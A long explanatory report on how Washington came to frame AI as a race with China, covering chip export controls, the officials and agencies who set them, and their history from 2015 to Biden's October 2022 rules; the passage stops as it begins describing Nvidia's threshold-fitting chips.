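# The US-China AI Race in Washington Politics, from Obama to Trump's Second Term

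## What is the AI race with China, and who in Washington decides policy on it?

Since about 2016, Republicans and Democrats in Washington have described artificial intelligence (AI) as a race against China that the United States must win. Administrations of both parties have used this description to justify opposite policies. From October 2022, Joe Biden's administration cut Chinese buyers off from the most advanced American AI chips. *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes one purpose as to "choke off China's access to the future of AI". In January 2026, Donald Trump's second administration reopened part of that market, and Chinese companies could again hope to buy the H200, an older but still powerful chip from the American designer Nvidia. The official notice, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision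 to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), cited "the national security benefits of U.S. leadership in artificial intelligence" as the reason.

Much of this disagreement comes from people meaning different things by "winning." The rest comes from American export law, because it leaves the choice to a few people around the president.

### Caring about the race and wanting something from it

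Political scientists use the word salience for how much an issue matters to people. *Issue Salience and Political Decisions* (Moniz and Wlezien, 2020) points out that scholars sometimes use it to mean importance and sometimes attention, and that they apply it to voters, policymakers and the press. In either sense, salience is separate from which policy someone favors. A politician who cares a great deal about beating China may want more chip sales or fewer.

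In January 2026, two House members invoked the AI race with China for different purposes, according to Roll Call's *Winning the AI ‘arms race’ holds appeal for both parties*. Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the Energy and Commerce Committee, said the country "is in an AI arms race with China" while his committee worked on a bill to let the president waive some environmental requirements for mineral refineries. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Affairs Committee, cited the race when he attacked Trump for letting chips go to China. A third member, Utah Republican Blake Moore, was getting tired of the phrase, saying "we just keep saying it and what strategies do we have?"

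Race framing means presenting AI policy as a contest with China that the United States must win. Joe Khawam, a former State Department lawyer whom Roll Call interviewed, accepts that the competition is real but thinks politicians use the story to "unlock" policies that should be judged on their own merits, such as faster construction permits and overriding state AI laws. R. David Edelman, who worked on technology policy in Barack Obama's White House, goes further in Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026), describing the race, on the American side, as mostly a rationalisation that comes after the policy. That is one participant's judgment and hard to test, but it fits the variety of policies that members of Congress have justified by citing the race.

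Officials and voters can also differ in how much they care about an issue. *The political salience of EU policies* (Beyers, Dür and Wonka, 2017) compared how much weight citizens, interest groups, policymakers and the media gave to 125 pieces of European Union policy, and found considerable differences between the groups, along with some links. Salience is harder to measure among officials than among voters. *Measuring Issue Salience* (Epstein and Segal, 2000) dealt with Supreme Court justices, who can't be surveyed about which cases matter to them, so scholars have to use indirect measures. For Congress, the obvious ones are hearings, bills and speeches. Moore's complaint applies to these measures, because a phrase that everybody uses is weak evidence that the speaker cares.

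To measure how much voters care about an issue, pollsters usually ask people to name the most important problem facing the country, according to Good Authority (2024), a site where political scientists write for general readers. Pollsters can also ask how important a particular issue is, but respondents can then call every issue important. A RAND survey in spring 2025 found that 37 percent of respondents rated American leadership in AI as "critical", but it did not establish where they would rank it against, say, the price of electricity. Export licensing probably matters a lot to officials and little to voters. If so, an official who reverses a licensing policy has to answer mainly to other officials, companies and a few congressional committees.

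### Where people put the finish line

To some people, the AI race is a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. They often expect such AI to help build its own successors, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026), from Rhodium Group, a research firm that follows China, traces the present argument over chips to this idea. If self-improvement gives the frontrunner a decisive lead, delaying Chinese laboratories by a few months could decide the race and would be worth the lost chip revenue. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, argues for tight controls on these grounds. People who expect AI's effects to arrive gradually have far less reason to give up that revenue.

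The race can also be measured by who has the most capable models today. A Commerce Department analysis put DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese model, only about eight months behind the American frontier, according to Axios' *The 3 big conflicts in AI race against China*. Withholding chips is one way to protect that lead, but no chip rule directly stops a Chinese developer from narrowing it by distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A government that measures the race this way will therefore work to protect the models themselves.

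If the race is measured by computing power, a Chinese company gains nearly as much from renting time on a data centre in Malaysia as from owning the hardware, so a control that covers only shipments misses a major source of computing power. Rhodium Group estimated that if Washington cracked down on smuggling and overseas rental and withdrew the H200 licences, the United States would have about 12 times the computing power available to Chinese firms in 2027. If it instead steered Chinese customers to American cloud companies, the lead would peak at about 7 times that year and then shrink. Both estimates depend heavily on how many chips China can make for itself. Measuring the race by computing power also has consequences at home, since data centres need electricity. Andy Barr, a Kentucky Republican, has used the race to argue for more coal.

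Treating the race as a contest for world market share leads to nearly the opposite policy on chips. The Trump administration wrote in its AI Action Plan of July 2025 that "whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards." On that view, the United States gains when foreign customers build on American chips and loses when they turn to the Chinese company Huawei. The plan discussed exports to countries that join an American "AI alliance", but Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, applied the idea to China. He argued that selling China less powerful chips keeps it dependent on the United States and weakens its reason to develop alternatives. Caputo and Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, report that he largely persuaded Trump and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick.

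People concerned about military use care about who gets the chips and what they are used for. Until 2020, the Commerce Department did not require licences for certain sales to Chinese military firms if the goods were for non-military purposes, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). That approach works only if officials can tell military from non-military purposes. This is difficult because of Beijing's policy of military-civil fusion, under which it tries to use commercial advances for military purposes. American officials have cited the policy as a reason for controls on the whole country.

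Few politicians say which of these they mean, and one person can mean several at once. It is also unclear whether Beijing has chosen any of them. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at Brookings, thinks its main goal is to get AI into factories, hospitals and government services. Edelman thinks this is the contest that matters for the United States too, which would make cheap, efficient models and a better power grid more important than a few months' lead in the laboratory.

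### How a chip export control works

Chips, or semiconductors, are usually smaller than a postage stamp and contain billions of components that store, move and process data, according to GAO, the auditing office of Congress. Training an AI model means repeating simple arithmetic an enormous number of times, and chips called graphics processing units (GPUs) do many of those calculations at once. The trained model needs the same hardware to answer users' questions. A laboratory with fewer or slower chips must train smaller models, wait longer or find a more efficient method. Advanced chips are convenient to control because they are physical objects that few factories can make, whereas software can be copied in seconds.

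The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the Commerce Department, writes the export rules. It keeps a list of goods and technology with both civilian and military uses, called "dual-use" items, and defines them by technical thresholds. For AI chips the main threshold is based on total processing performance, which is the number of operations a chip can do each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers involved. An H200 does about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores a little over 15,800. Designers can aim just below such a threshold, and Nvidia has more than once built a chip for China that fell just under the one in force at the time.

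A company must apply to BIS for a licence to ship a controlled chip to a controlled destination. The application covers the product, the buyer and the use, and the Departments of Defense, State and Energy help review it. Under the foreign direct product rule, BIS can also require a licence for some goods that foreign factories make with American technology, software or equipment.

BIS also restricts particular buyers. Its Entity List names foreign companies and people whose activities it considers contrary, or likely to become contrary, to American security or foreign policy. Suppliers need a licence to sell them many items that would not otherwise require one. The list's weakness is that it covers only those it names. In November 2020 Huawei, which was on the list, sold its Honor business to a consortium backed by the Chinese state. BIS did not list Honor, which then resumed dealing with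 American suppliers, according to the Congressional Research Service.

Whether an exporter can get a licence depends more on the review policy than on the rule's technical detail. Under a presumption of denial, officials refuse an application unless there is a strong reason to approve it, while under case-by-case review they judge it on its merits against stated conditions. The January 2026 change moved the H200 and comparable chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for exports from the United States to China. The exporter must show, for instance, that American customers will not wait longer for their own orders, and an application without the required certifications again faces a presumption of denial. The Bureau of Industry and Security expected about 100 more applications a year as a result, because companies are more likely to apply when they have a chance of approval.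 Approval remains discretionary, so a government could approve a great many chips or almost none under the same rule.

### Who decides

Congress restored the president's authority over dual-use exports in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. BIS runs the export control system and chairs the discussions with other departments (Congressional Research Service, 2021). In practice, a president can announce a decision before BIS issues the rule for it. Trump announced on December 8, 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China in return for a 25 percent payment to the government, and BIS issued the rule five weeks later, according to a legal note on JD Supra.

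Some of the president's advisers have influence over AI policy but little formal power. The official informally called the "AI czar" coordinates AI policy from the White House. David Sacks, a technology investor, held the role until spring 2026, and in October it went to Jay Clayton, who is also director of national intelligence. Clayton leads a task force that Trump named the Super Intelligence Force, using his preferred term for AI. It answers to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), and has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). Its members and the officials around it disagree about a good deal. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) places Wiles and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, among those who want some oversight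 of AI companies, and Sacks and the Pentagon's Emil Michael among those wary of it. Scott Kupor, one of the task force's leaders, told Curi there was "no daylight" among them on the need to win.

Two White House offices have a less public role. The National Security Council brings the departments together on security questions and can press them towards a common position. The Office of Science and Technology Policy, which does not grant licences, advises the president on research and technology and helped write the AI Action Plan.

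The Treasury is not formally in charge of chip licensing either, but Bessent leads economic talks with China, and export controls have become part of those talks. In July 2025 BIS dropped a licence requirement for chip-design software after Beijing agreed to resume licensing exports of rare-earth magnets to American companies.

A dispute in November 2026 over Megaspeed, a Singapore company accused of diverting American chips to China, gave an unusually clear view of how these people share power. *Bessent puts Megaspeed heat on Lutnick* (Lotz, 2026) reported Bessent's statement on television that the Treasury, Defense and State Departments and the US Trade Representative had wanted the firm on the Entity List for months, "but Commerce has the pen". Six unnamed senior sources told Caputo and Curi that Trump had approved action against suspected diversion three times that year and that Lutnick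 had stalled. Most of what those sources said favours Lutnick's opponents, and a Commerce spokesperson denied one of the confrontations they described. But Bessent's remark was on the record, and it supports the central point that Commerce can delay a listing even when the other four agencies want it.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) listed Megaspeed on November 23. A week earlier, it had announced a rule on Chinese companies' remote use of American chips. Its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Agencies do not usually disclaim authorship of their own regulations, but pressure on BIS from above is not new. The House Foreign Affairs Committee (2024) observed, with approval, that the White House had taken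 more control of the bureau under both Biden and Trump in his first term.

Congress mostly sets the rules that the executive branch works under. It passed the 2018 export law as part of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence bill, which members like to use for other measures because it always passes. Congress can also require or forbid specific controls, and it can put pressure on officials through hearings. The 2018 law already bars BIS from charging a fee for considering or issuing an export licence, which is one reason lawyers have questioned payments like the one Trump announced for the H200.

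Within those limits, the executive branch hardly needs Congress. The 2018 act lets officials decide which items to control, which buyers to list and when to require a licence. It also exempts them from the usual duty to publish a proposal and take public comments before a regulation becomes binding. The January 2026 rule took effect the day it was published, as did the November rule on remote access. The November rule also added licence requirements for five countries, including Malaysia and Brazil, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), which the law firm Morrison Foerster wrote for its clients.

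Undoing a rule is just as easy. In September 2025 BIS extended its restrictions to affiliates of certain listed companies, which would have narrowed the gap that let Honor avoid them. About six weeks later it suspended the rule for a year. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) prolonged the suspension to January 10, 2027. Congress voted on none of these changes. The House committee wanted Congress to write the tougher approach into law so that it would last, but a president who wants to keep discretion over the rules can veto such a bill, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both houses.

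## How did Washington come to see AI as a race with China?

In 2015, the United States was already refusing to sell China some advanced processors, but hardly anyone in Washington was worried about Chinese AI. Over the next six years, politicians, defence officials and technology executives took up the idea of an AI race. Their aim was usually to get research money at first, and later also military contracts, lighter regulation and limits on what China could buy.

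### The Intel refusal of 2015

In February 2015 the Bureau of Industry and Security added a Chinese military university and three national supercomputing centres to its Entity List. The bureau's *Addition of Certain Persons to the Entity List* (2015) cites nuclear weapons as the reason. The university had used American parts to build the Tianhe-1A and Tianhe-2 supercomputers, which officials linked to "nuclear explosive activities". Tianhe-2 had been the world's fastest computer since June 2013, according to eWeek, and it ran on Intel processors.

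Intel told The Register (2015) that the Commerce Department had informed it the previous August that it needed a licence to ship chips for certain Chinese supercomputers. Intel applied, and Commerce refused. China responded that summer by requiring licences for exports of its own supercomputer hardware, on unspecified national security grounds, according to *High performance computing* (2015).

AI played no part in the official explanation. But the case resembles the later chip controls in one respect, because officials were restricting an ordinary commercial processor for what tens of thousands of them could do together. BIS's formal policy toward the four Chinese institutions was fairly mild. It promised them case-by-case review, while the Pakistani and Emirati buyers in the same notice faced a presumption of denial.

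### Two views of AI in 2016

Barack Obama's White House published its main thoughts on AI in October 2016, and they had little to do with competing with other countries. The National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) dealt mostly with self-driving cars, drones, jobs, fairness and safety. It treated other countries mainly as research partners. It named six governments with which the United States had discussed AI (Japan, South Korea, Germany, Poland, the United Kingdom and Italy), and China was not one of them. The report did recommend that the government monitor AI abroad for early warning of important changes. But the council thought it very unlikely that machines would match general human intelligence within 20 years, so it had no reason to think a few months' lead could be decisive.

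A companion document, NITRD's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan*, came from the federal programme that coordinates computing research. It reported that the United States no longer published the most journal articles on deep learning, the technique behind most recent progress in AI, and had also lost the lead in articles that other researchers had cited at least once. The sentence reporting this did not name the new leader, but the plan's charts gave figures by country, and Futurism's *China Has Overtaken the U.S. In AI Research* took its headline from them. The count was a weak measure of who was ahead, since it included any journal article containing a phrase such as "deep learning". The plan cited it in arguing for long-term federal research funding. In December the administration published a third report, the White House's *Artificial Intelligence,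 Automation, and the Economy* (2016), about the American economy.

Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, was blunter. In late November 2016 he chaired what his staff described as the first congressional hearing devoted entirely to AI. Most of his opening statement was optimistic about medicine, traffic and economic growth, as reproduced in the Office of Sen. Ted Cruz's *Sen. Cruz Chairs First Congressional Hearing on Artificial Intelligence*. Then he warned that American leadership "could soon change", citing a newspaper report that Chinese internet companies wanted to compete head-to-head with the United States in AI. He said that losing the lead to "China, Russia and other foreign governments" could have implications for national security. Other members of the subcommittee echoed him, according to the Computing Research Association's *Senate Committee Examines the “Dawn of Artificial Intelligence”*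 (2016).

Cruz asked Congress to do little more than learn about AI. Engadget's *US lead on AI will shrink without more funding and education* (2016) reported that his witnesses went further, arguing that China, India and others would overtake American research unless the United States trained far more experts. Three of the five witnesses, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, Andrew Moore of Carnegie Mellon University and Steve Chien of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, later sat on the national commission that did the most to make the idea of a race with China official doctrine.

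### China's 2017 plan and its American readers

In 2014 Pentagon planners looked at estimates of Chinese military investment with what one of them called a "palpable sense of alarm" and started searching for technologies that would restore the American advantage (Barnes and Chin, *The New Arms Race in AI*, 2018). This search became the Third Offset Strategy, which was based on the idea that rapid advances in AI would define the next generation of warfare. By February 2017 the New York Times was using the phrase "arms race" in a headline, *China Gains on the U.S. in the Artificial Intelligence Arms Race* (2017).

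Beijing gave much stronger support to the idea of a race five months later, on July 20, 2017, when the State Council, China's cabinet, released its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. In it, the government called AI "a new focus of international competition" and set goals for 2020, 2025 and 2030, according to DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017). By 2030 it wanted a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan. It also wanted AI to help with an ageing population, health care, city management, social control and national defence. The government admitted that China lacked major original results in basic theory and lagged in high-end chips.

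Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google's parent company, Alphabet, did more than any other American to publicise these goals. He summarised them in more forceful language than the original at a Washington conference in November 2017, and Defense One's *China Will Surpass US in AI Around 2025, Says Google's Eric Schmidt* (2017) quoted him.

| Year | The State Council's goal | Schmidt's summary |
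| --- | --- | --- |
| 2020 | Chinese AI is "in step with globally advanced levels" | "they will have caught up" |
| 2025 | "some technologies and applications" lead the world | "they will be better than us" |
| 2030 | China is "the world's primary AI innovation center" | "they will dominate" |

The biggest change is in the middle row, where "leading in some technologies" turned into "being better overall". The think tank CNAS published a commentary the next month that made the same change, saying China had announced that it would lead the world in AI by 2025. Schmidt himself wanted a national AI strategy but disliked the term "arms race", partly because he thought it wrong to define AI as a weapon.

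Robert Work, who had recently left as deputy defence secretary, told Clark (2017) in *Our Artificial Intelligence ‘Sputnik Moment’ Is Now* that hearing Schmidt speak had reminded him of the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev threatening to bury the West. The comparison with Sputnik, the Soviet satellite whose 1957 launch shocked Americans into spending heavily on science, spread quickly. Some people in the military and Silicon Valley had scoffed at the plan that summer, though, according to CNAS's *China’s Artificial Intelligence Strategy Poses a Credible Threat to U.S. Tech Leadership* (2017). In late November CNAS published a study of China's military AI by Elsa Kania, who called China a "true peer" that might overtake the United States. The BBC's *World power 'threatened' by Chinese AI* (2017) reported that one expert thought this could be "sabre-rattling".

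Kania was one of the plan's four translators, and they interpreted it differently. *China’s Plan to ‘Lead’ in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017) sets out three readings. Rogier Creemers thought the plan lacked the clear objective of a moonshot and compared it to a list for Santa, with little on how to achieve its aims except by spending. He warned against seeing it merely as a bid for world domination, because China's leaders were mainly thinking about problems at home. Paul Triolo and Graham Webster saw a science ministry trying to stay relevant and expected private companies to do the important work. Kania took the plan's ambition more seriously, pointing to the funding and the commitment to share advances between civilian and military users.

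Both Creemers and Kania could cite passages that supported their readings. But Kania's reading was much more useful than Creemers's to a defence official preparing a budget, and Schmidt's three short sentences were the most useful of all.

In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his lab needed billions of dollars in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which openly criticizes the race framing, takes the story from The New Yorker.

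In April 2018, Mark Zuckerberg used the argument to discourage regulation. Facebook's founder was testifying to the Senate because Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users, and senators were considering tighter rules. He called Chinese internet companies "a real strategic and competitive threat" and said that if the United States restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition, American companies would fall behind Chinese competitors working under different rules. Transformer points out that two years earlier he had gone jogging in Tiananmen Square while courting the Chinese government. His testimony is an early example of an executive citing China to argue for less regulation, which became far more common once there were AI laws to oppose.

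### Was AI the reason for Trump's first-term controls?

Donald Trump's main statement on AI in his first term was an executive order of February 11, 2019, "Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence". It launched the American AI Initiative, a government-wide effort to "promote and protect" American AI, according to NITRD's *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2019). The order directed agencies to give AI research priority in their budgets but provided no new money. Later that year Mark Esper, the defence secretary, cited China's ambitions when he urged technology companies to work with the military.

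The administration did much more to restrict Chinese companies, but AI was rarely the stated reason. BIS added Huawei, the telecommunications company, to the Entity List in May 2019, after the Justice Department had accused it of evading sanctions on Iran. Officials also feared that Beijing could spy through Huawei's 5G mobile networks. In October 2019 BIS listed several of China's best-known AI companies, including SenseTime and Megvii, for their role in the surveillance of Uyghurs and other Muslims in Xinjiang. The most direct control on AI technology in those years took effect in January 2020 and covered a narrow kind of software for analysing satellite images. It required a licence for exports to every destination except Canada, so it did not single out China.

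AI mattered more in the administration's actions against Chinese chipmaking. Chip factories print circuits onto silicon with lithography machines, and only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the most advanced kind, which use extreme ultraviolet light. The Dutch government had licensed ASML to ship one to the Chinese chipmaker SMIC, which had ordered it, but American officials pressed the Dutch to stop the sale. The licence lapsed in mid-2019, the Dutch did not renew it, and ASML never shipped the machine. In December 2020 BIS put SMIC on the Entity List, citing its ties to the Chinese military. BIS set a presumption of denial for licences to export equipment used only to make the most advanced generations of chips, and case-by-case review for other licences.

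Chips of those generations go into phones, telecommunications equipment and weapons as well as AI systems, so AI was probably one reason among several for the pressure on ASML and SMIC, and a minor one in Huawei's case. The measures affected AI more than the stated motives suggest. In 2020 BIS extended the foreign direct product rule to chips that foreign factories made for Huawei. This cut Huawei off from TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer that had been making its AI processors. It also gave later administrations tested methods for controlling chips made abroad.

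### The National Security Commission on AI

The 2018 defence bill that contained the new export control law also created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI). According to the mandate quoted in the NSCAI's *Final Report*, Congress asked it how to develop AI to meet "the national security and defense needs of the United States". The commission's job was to work out how to compete, and nobody had asked it whether AI should be seen as a competition. Klare (2021), writing from the arms-control side in *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers*, observed that the effort had assumed from the start a struggle with rivals to turn AI into weapons.

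Members of Congress and the secretaries of defence and commerce chose the 15 commissioners, according to The Washington Times (2021). Schmidt was the chairman and Work his deputy, so two of the most outspoken figures of November 2017 now led an official inquiry. Schmidt was still on Alphabet's board when the commission started work in early 2019, and he remained a large shareholder after leaving the board that June. The other members included Safra Catz, who ran Oracle; Andy Jassy, who ran Amazon's cloud business; Horvitz of Microsoft; and Moore, who had moved to Google's cloud division. Transformer fairly describes the commission as "stacked with industry insiders", although it also had former officials and academics.

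The commissioners unanimously approved their final report on March 1, 2021, according to Datanami's *National Security Commission on AI Releases Final Report to Congress* (2021). In the 756-page report, they wrote that American technological predominance was under threat for the first time since the Second World War. ASIS International's *Council Urges American Investment in AI for Security, Competition, and Regulation* quotes them as writing that China had the "might, talent, and ambition" to take the lead in AI within a decade if trends did not change. They were less guarded in their conclusion, writing that "we must win the AI competition".

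The commission asked for $40 billion to expand AI research and open it to more people, and called this a "modest down payment", according to VentureBeat. It expected federal spending on AI to reach hundreds of billions of dollars in the coming years. It also wanted the Defense Department and intelligence agencies to be "AI-ready" by 2025, as Defense One's *US Unprepared for AI Competition with China, Commission Finds* (2021) reported. According to Transformer, it proposed a fivefold increase in Pentagon AI spending.

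The commissioners worried that the United States depended on factories in Taiwan for its most advanced chips. They wanted to rebuild manufacturing at home, with the help of a large tax credit, and to stay at least two generations ahead of China. A generation is a step to smaller and more efficient circuits. Slowing China down would make it easier to keep that lead, and the commission recommended tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment. It wanted the Netherlands and Japan to join in restricting exports of lithography machines. But it opposed a broad technological separation from China, warning that this could deprive American universities and companies of scarce talent, according to the South China Morning Post's *US must face artificial intelligence competition from China*.

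The commissioners' employers stood to gain from some of this advice. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle all sell cloud computing, and in December 2022 the Pentagon split a cloud contract worth up to $9 billion among them. They were the obvious bidders, so the contract is poor evidence that the commission's advice was self-serving. The equipment controls would cost American toolmakers sales in China, and no commissioner came from a toolmaker. Industry ties probably made it easier for the commission to recommend spending, but they are not evidence that its view of China was wrong.

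The clearest link between the commission and later policy is Jason Matheny, a commissioner who had founded the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. In 2021 he joined Biden's White House to work on technology and national security. Transformer, relying on reporting by WIRED, traces the key work on the October 2022 chip controls to a small group that included Matheny, Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan, and presents this as a sign of the commission's lasting influence on who made policy. But only Matheny had been on the commission, and the ties Transformer describes among the three are CSET and the White House science office. The people who designed the controls had been thinking about chips for some time, and the commission's report gave them a bipartisan document to cite.

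### From the Innovation and Competition Act to the CHIPS Act

Congress took up the spending half of the argument first. In May 2020, Senators Chuck Schumer, a New York Democrat, and Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, had proposed the Endless Frontier Act to put about $100 billion into research on AI, chips, quantum computing and other technologies. Shortly before the commission reported, Schumer, by then majority leader, told Senate committees to build a larger bill around the act. The Senate passed that bill, the United States Innovation and Competition Act, on June 8, 2021, by 68 to 32, with votes from 19 Republicans and almost all the Democrats.

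That was an unusually wide margin for a large spending bill in a Senate split 50–50. Some Republicans, including Marco Rubio, objected that the bill did too little to keep the money from companies with financial ties to China. Bernie Sanders, the only member of the Democratic caucus to vote no, objected to giving public money to profitable chip companies. Neither senator argued that the United States should stop competing with China.

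The parties agreed less in the House, which passed its own version, the America COMPETES Act, in February 2022 with only one Republican vote. Democrats had added trade and climate provisions that most Republicans would not accept. Negotiators dropped much of the disputed material, and Biden signed what remained as the CHIPS and Science Act on August 9, 2022. It provided about $52 billion for American chip manufacturing and research and a 25 percent tax credit for new factories. It also authorised a large increase in science budgets, which later Congresses would have to fund.

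The votes are good evidence that competition with China could bring the parties together, at least on subsidies, but weaker evidence about AI. A global chip shortage was stopping car production lines at the time, many members wanted a factory in their state, and AI was one technology on a long list. Still, companies that accepted the law's subsidies had to agree not to expand advanced chipmaking in China for ten years.

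## What did the Biden administration want its chip controls to do?

On September 16, 2022, about five weeks after Joe Biden signed the CHIPS Act, his national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, gave a speech on the other half of the policy, keeping technology away from China. He was speaking to the Special Competitive Studies Project, a group Eric Schmidt had founded to carry on the work of the national AI commission. Sullivan (2022), in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, described the old approach to export controls as a "sliding scale", on which the United States needed to stay only a couple of generations ahead, and he thought this was no longer enough. For foundational technologies such as advanced processors and memory chips, he said, "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible".

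A sliding scale raises the limit on what China may buy as American chips improve, while a policy of seeking the largest possible lead can leave the limit in place and let the gap grow. The commission had wanted the United States to stay at least two generations ahead in chipmaking, but Sullivan now told the commission's successor that no fixed lead was enough.

Sullivan also cited the war in Ukraine, where he said allied restrictions had forced Russia to put chips from dishwashers into military equipment. He concluded that export controls could wear down an adversary's forces as well as keep technology from it. But the plan for China came before the one for Russia, according to The Wire China, a magazine that interviewed more than two dozen current and former officials. At a Christmas party in 2021, Sullivan reportedly asked why the administration shouldn't use the foreign direct product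 rule on Russia too if it meant to use it on China.

### The officials behind the controls

When Biden took office, few people in government thought computing power would decide who led in AI. Ben Buchanan, a scholar of cyber operations, had made that case in *Foreign Affairs* in the summer of 2020, arguing that Washington should worry less about data and more about computing. Earlier that year, researchers at OpenAI, some of whom later founded Anthropic, had published "scaling laws", which showed that language models improve at a predictable rate as developers use more computing power to train them. OpenAI's GPT-3 then demonstrated this in practice. Buchanan recalled in ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, an interview recorded in late 2025, that this convinced him and others who were about to join the administration, though they couldn't yet prove it to anyone else.

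Buchanan, Tarun Chhabra and Saif Khan had written reports at CSET, Jason Matheny's research centre, on restricting chips and chipmaking machines. Matheny's exact role in the rule is harder to establish than Chhabra's. Buchanan remembers Matheny asking how many other technologies offered the United States similar leverage.

Chhabra ran technology policy at the National Security Council, and several former officials told The Wire China that he was a key architect of the controls. He got the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State Departments to cooperate. A former Commerce official said the team took existing law and "stretched the rubber band as far as it could go". Chris McGuire, who had led research for the national AI commission, also joined the team.

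Biden told his officials to keep the controls narrow and "use a scalpel", although his instruction on broader economic and technological competition with China was "Go for the jugular". Sullivan called the compromise "small yard, high fence", meaning tight restrictions on a few technologies. Biden had approved the plan by early 2022. Officials wanted to act before Chinese companies could get Nvidia's new H100 chip, and that August they told Nvidia privately that it needed licences to sell the H100 and the older A100 to China. China had just fired missiles into the waters around Taiwan in response to a visit by Nancy Pelosi, the House speaker. One former official said this made the work more urgent but was not the reason for it.

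### Did the plan depend on AGI?

Some officials came to believe that AGI might arrive soon and give lasting power to whichever country had it first. Transformer breaks this belief down into "short timelines", "fast takeoffs" and "decisive strategic advantage". Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, set out the assumptions in more detail, although they drew on company executives and other commentators rather than on Biden's staff. As an argument for withholding chips, it has six premises:

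1. Developers may well build AGI within a few years.
2. AGI will be able to do most AI research itself. Progress will then accelerate, and a small lead will grow until nobody can catch up.
3. The leader can turn better AI into overwhelming military power, for instance by using cyberattacks to disable an enemy's ability to retaliate.
4. The leader will be able to control its own AI.
5. The country with the most computing power is likely to get there first.
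6. The United States and its allies can hold down China's computing power until then.

The second premise is the strongest reason to give up chip revenue, because without it a lead of a few months might not grow. People who reject the fourth premise can accept most of the others and still think the race is pointless, since they expect whoever wins to lose control of the AI. The sixth premise is more likely to hold if AGI comes soon. Nathan Labenz, who interviewed Sullivan for the podcast The Cognitive Revolution in 2025, thought the controls would limit China in the short term but was much less sure about the 2030s, because China might have built its own chip industry by then.

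Buchanan told ChinaTalk that officials had justified the controls by pointing to nuclear weapons and codebreaking, and that "those policies don't need AGI assumptions to be smart policies". Sullivan similarly said the original purpose was to avoid giving a serious competitor something it could use to gain a military or intelligence advantage. Language models later changed what officials thought belonged in the "yard" of restricted technologies. Sullivan considered powerful AI within a few years a "distinct possibility" that policy had to allow for.

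Both officials were speaking after the event, and both had reason to present the policy as sound whatever happens with AGI. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* gives AGI a larger role from the beginning, linking the October 2022 controls to fears about what China might do if it built AGI first. The timing somewhat supports the officials, since the first rule came out almost eight weeks before ChatGPT. One can also defend that rule with only the last two premises and the modest claim that better AI helps armies and spies.

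The prospect of AGI probably had more influence on the later rules, for which the administration accepted higher costs and restricted many more countries. By the end, Buchanan was openly preparing for AGI. He told Ezra Klein of the New York Times, in *The Government Knows AGI Is Coming*, that he and his colleagues had been building a foundation for a technology that would arrive after they left office.

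### The first rule, October 7, 2022

The official explanation was mostly military. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) that China was using advanced computing to speed up military decisions, design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, and track its citizens. The bureau mentioned Beijing's aim of leading the world in AI by 2030 only as background.

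Citing military-civil fusion, BIS now restricted exports to China as a whole instead of exports to particular buyers or for military uses. It required a licence to send China any chip above a certain performance level, or any computer containing one, and applied a presumption of denial to most applications. BIS expected to receive 1,600 more applications a year as a result.

The rule also covered chips made outside the United States. TSMC makes Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, so BIS used the foreign direct product rule to control them, as it had with Huawei's in 2020. BIS applied a stricter version to 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List, including SenseTime, Megvii and the four supercomputing institutions from the Intel case of 2015.

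To stop China from making its own advanced chips, BIS restricted supplies to the Chinese factories that produced them. For processors, the threshold was the 16- or 14-nanometre generation, which was already several years old. BIS set similar thresholds for two kinds of memory. It reviewed licence applications case by case for factories in China that belonged to American or allied companies. American citizens, residents and companies also needed a licence to help an advanced Chinese factory, even if they supplied no American goods.

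### How Nvidia designed chips to fit the limits

Under the October 2022 controls, BIS restricted a chip only if it both scored at least 4,800 on the measure that BIS later named total processing performance and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more.

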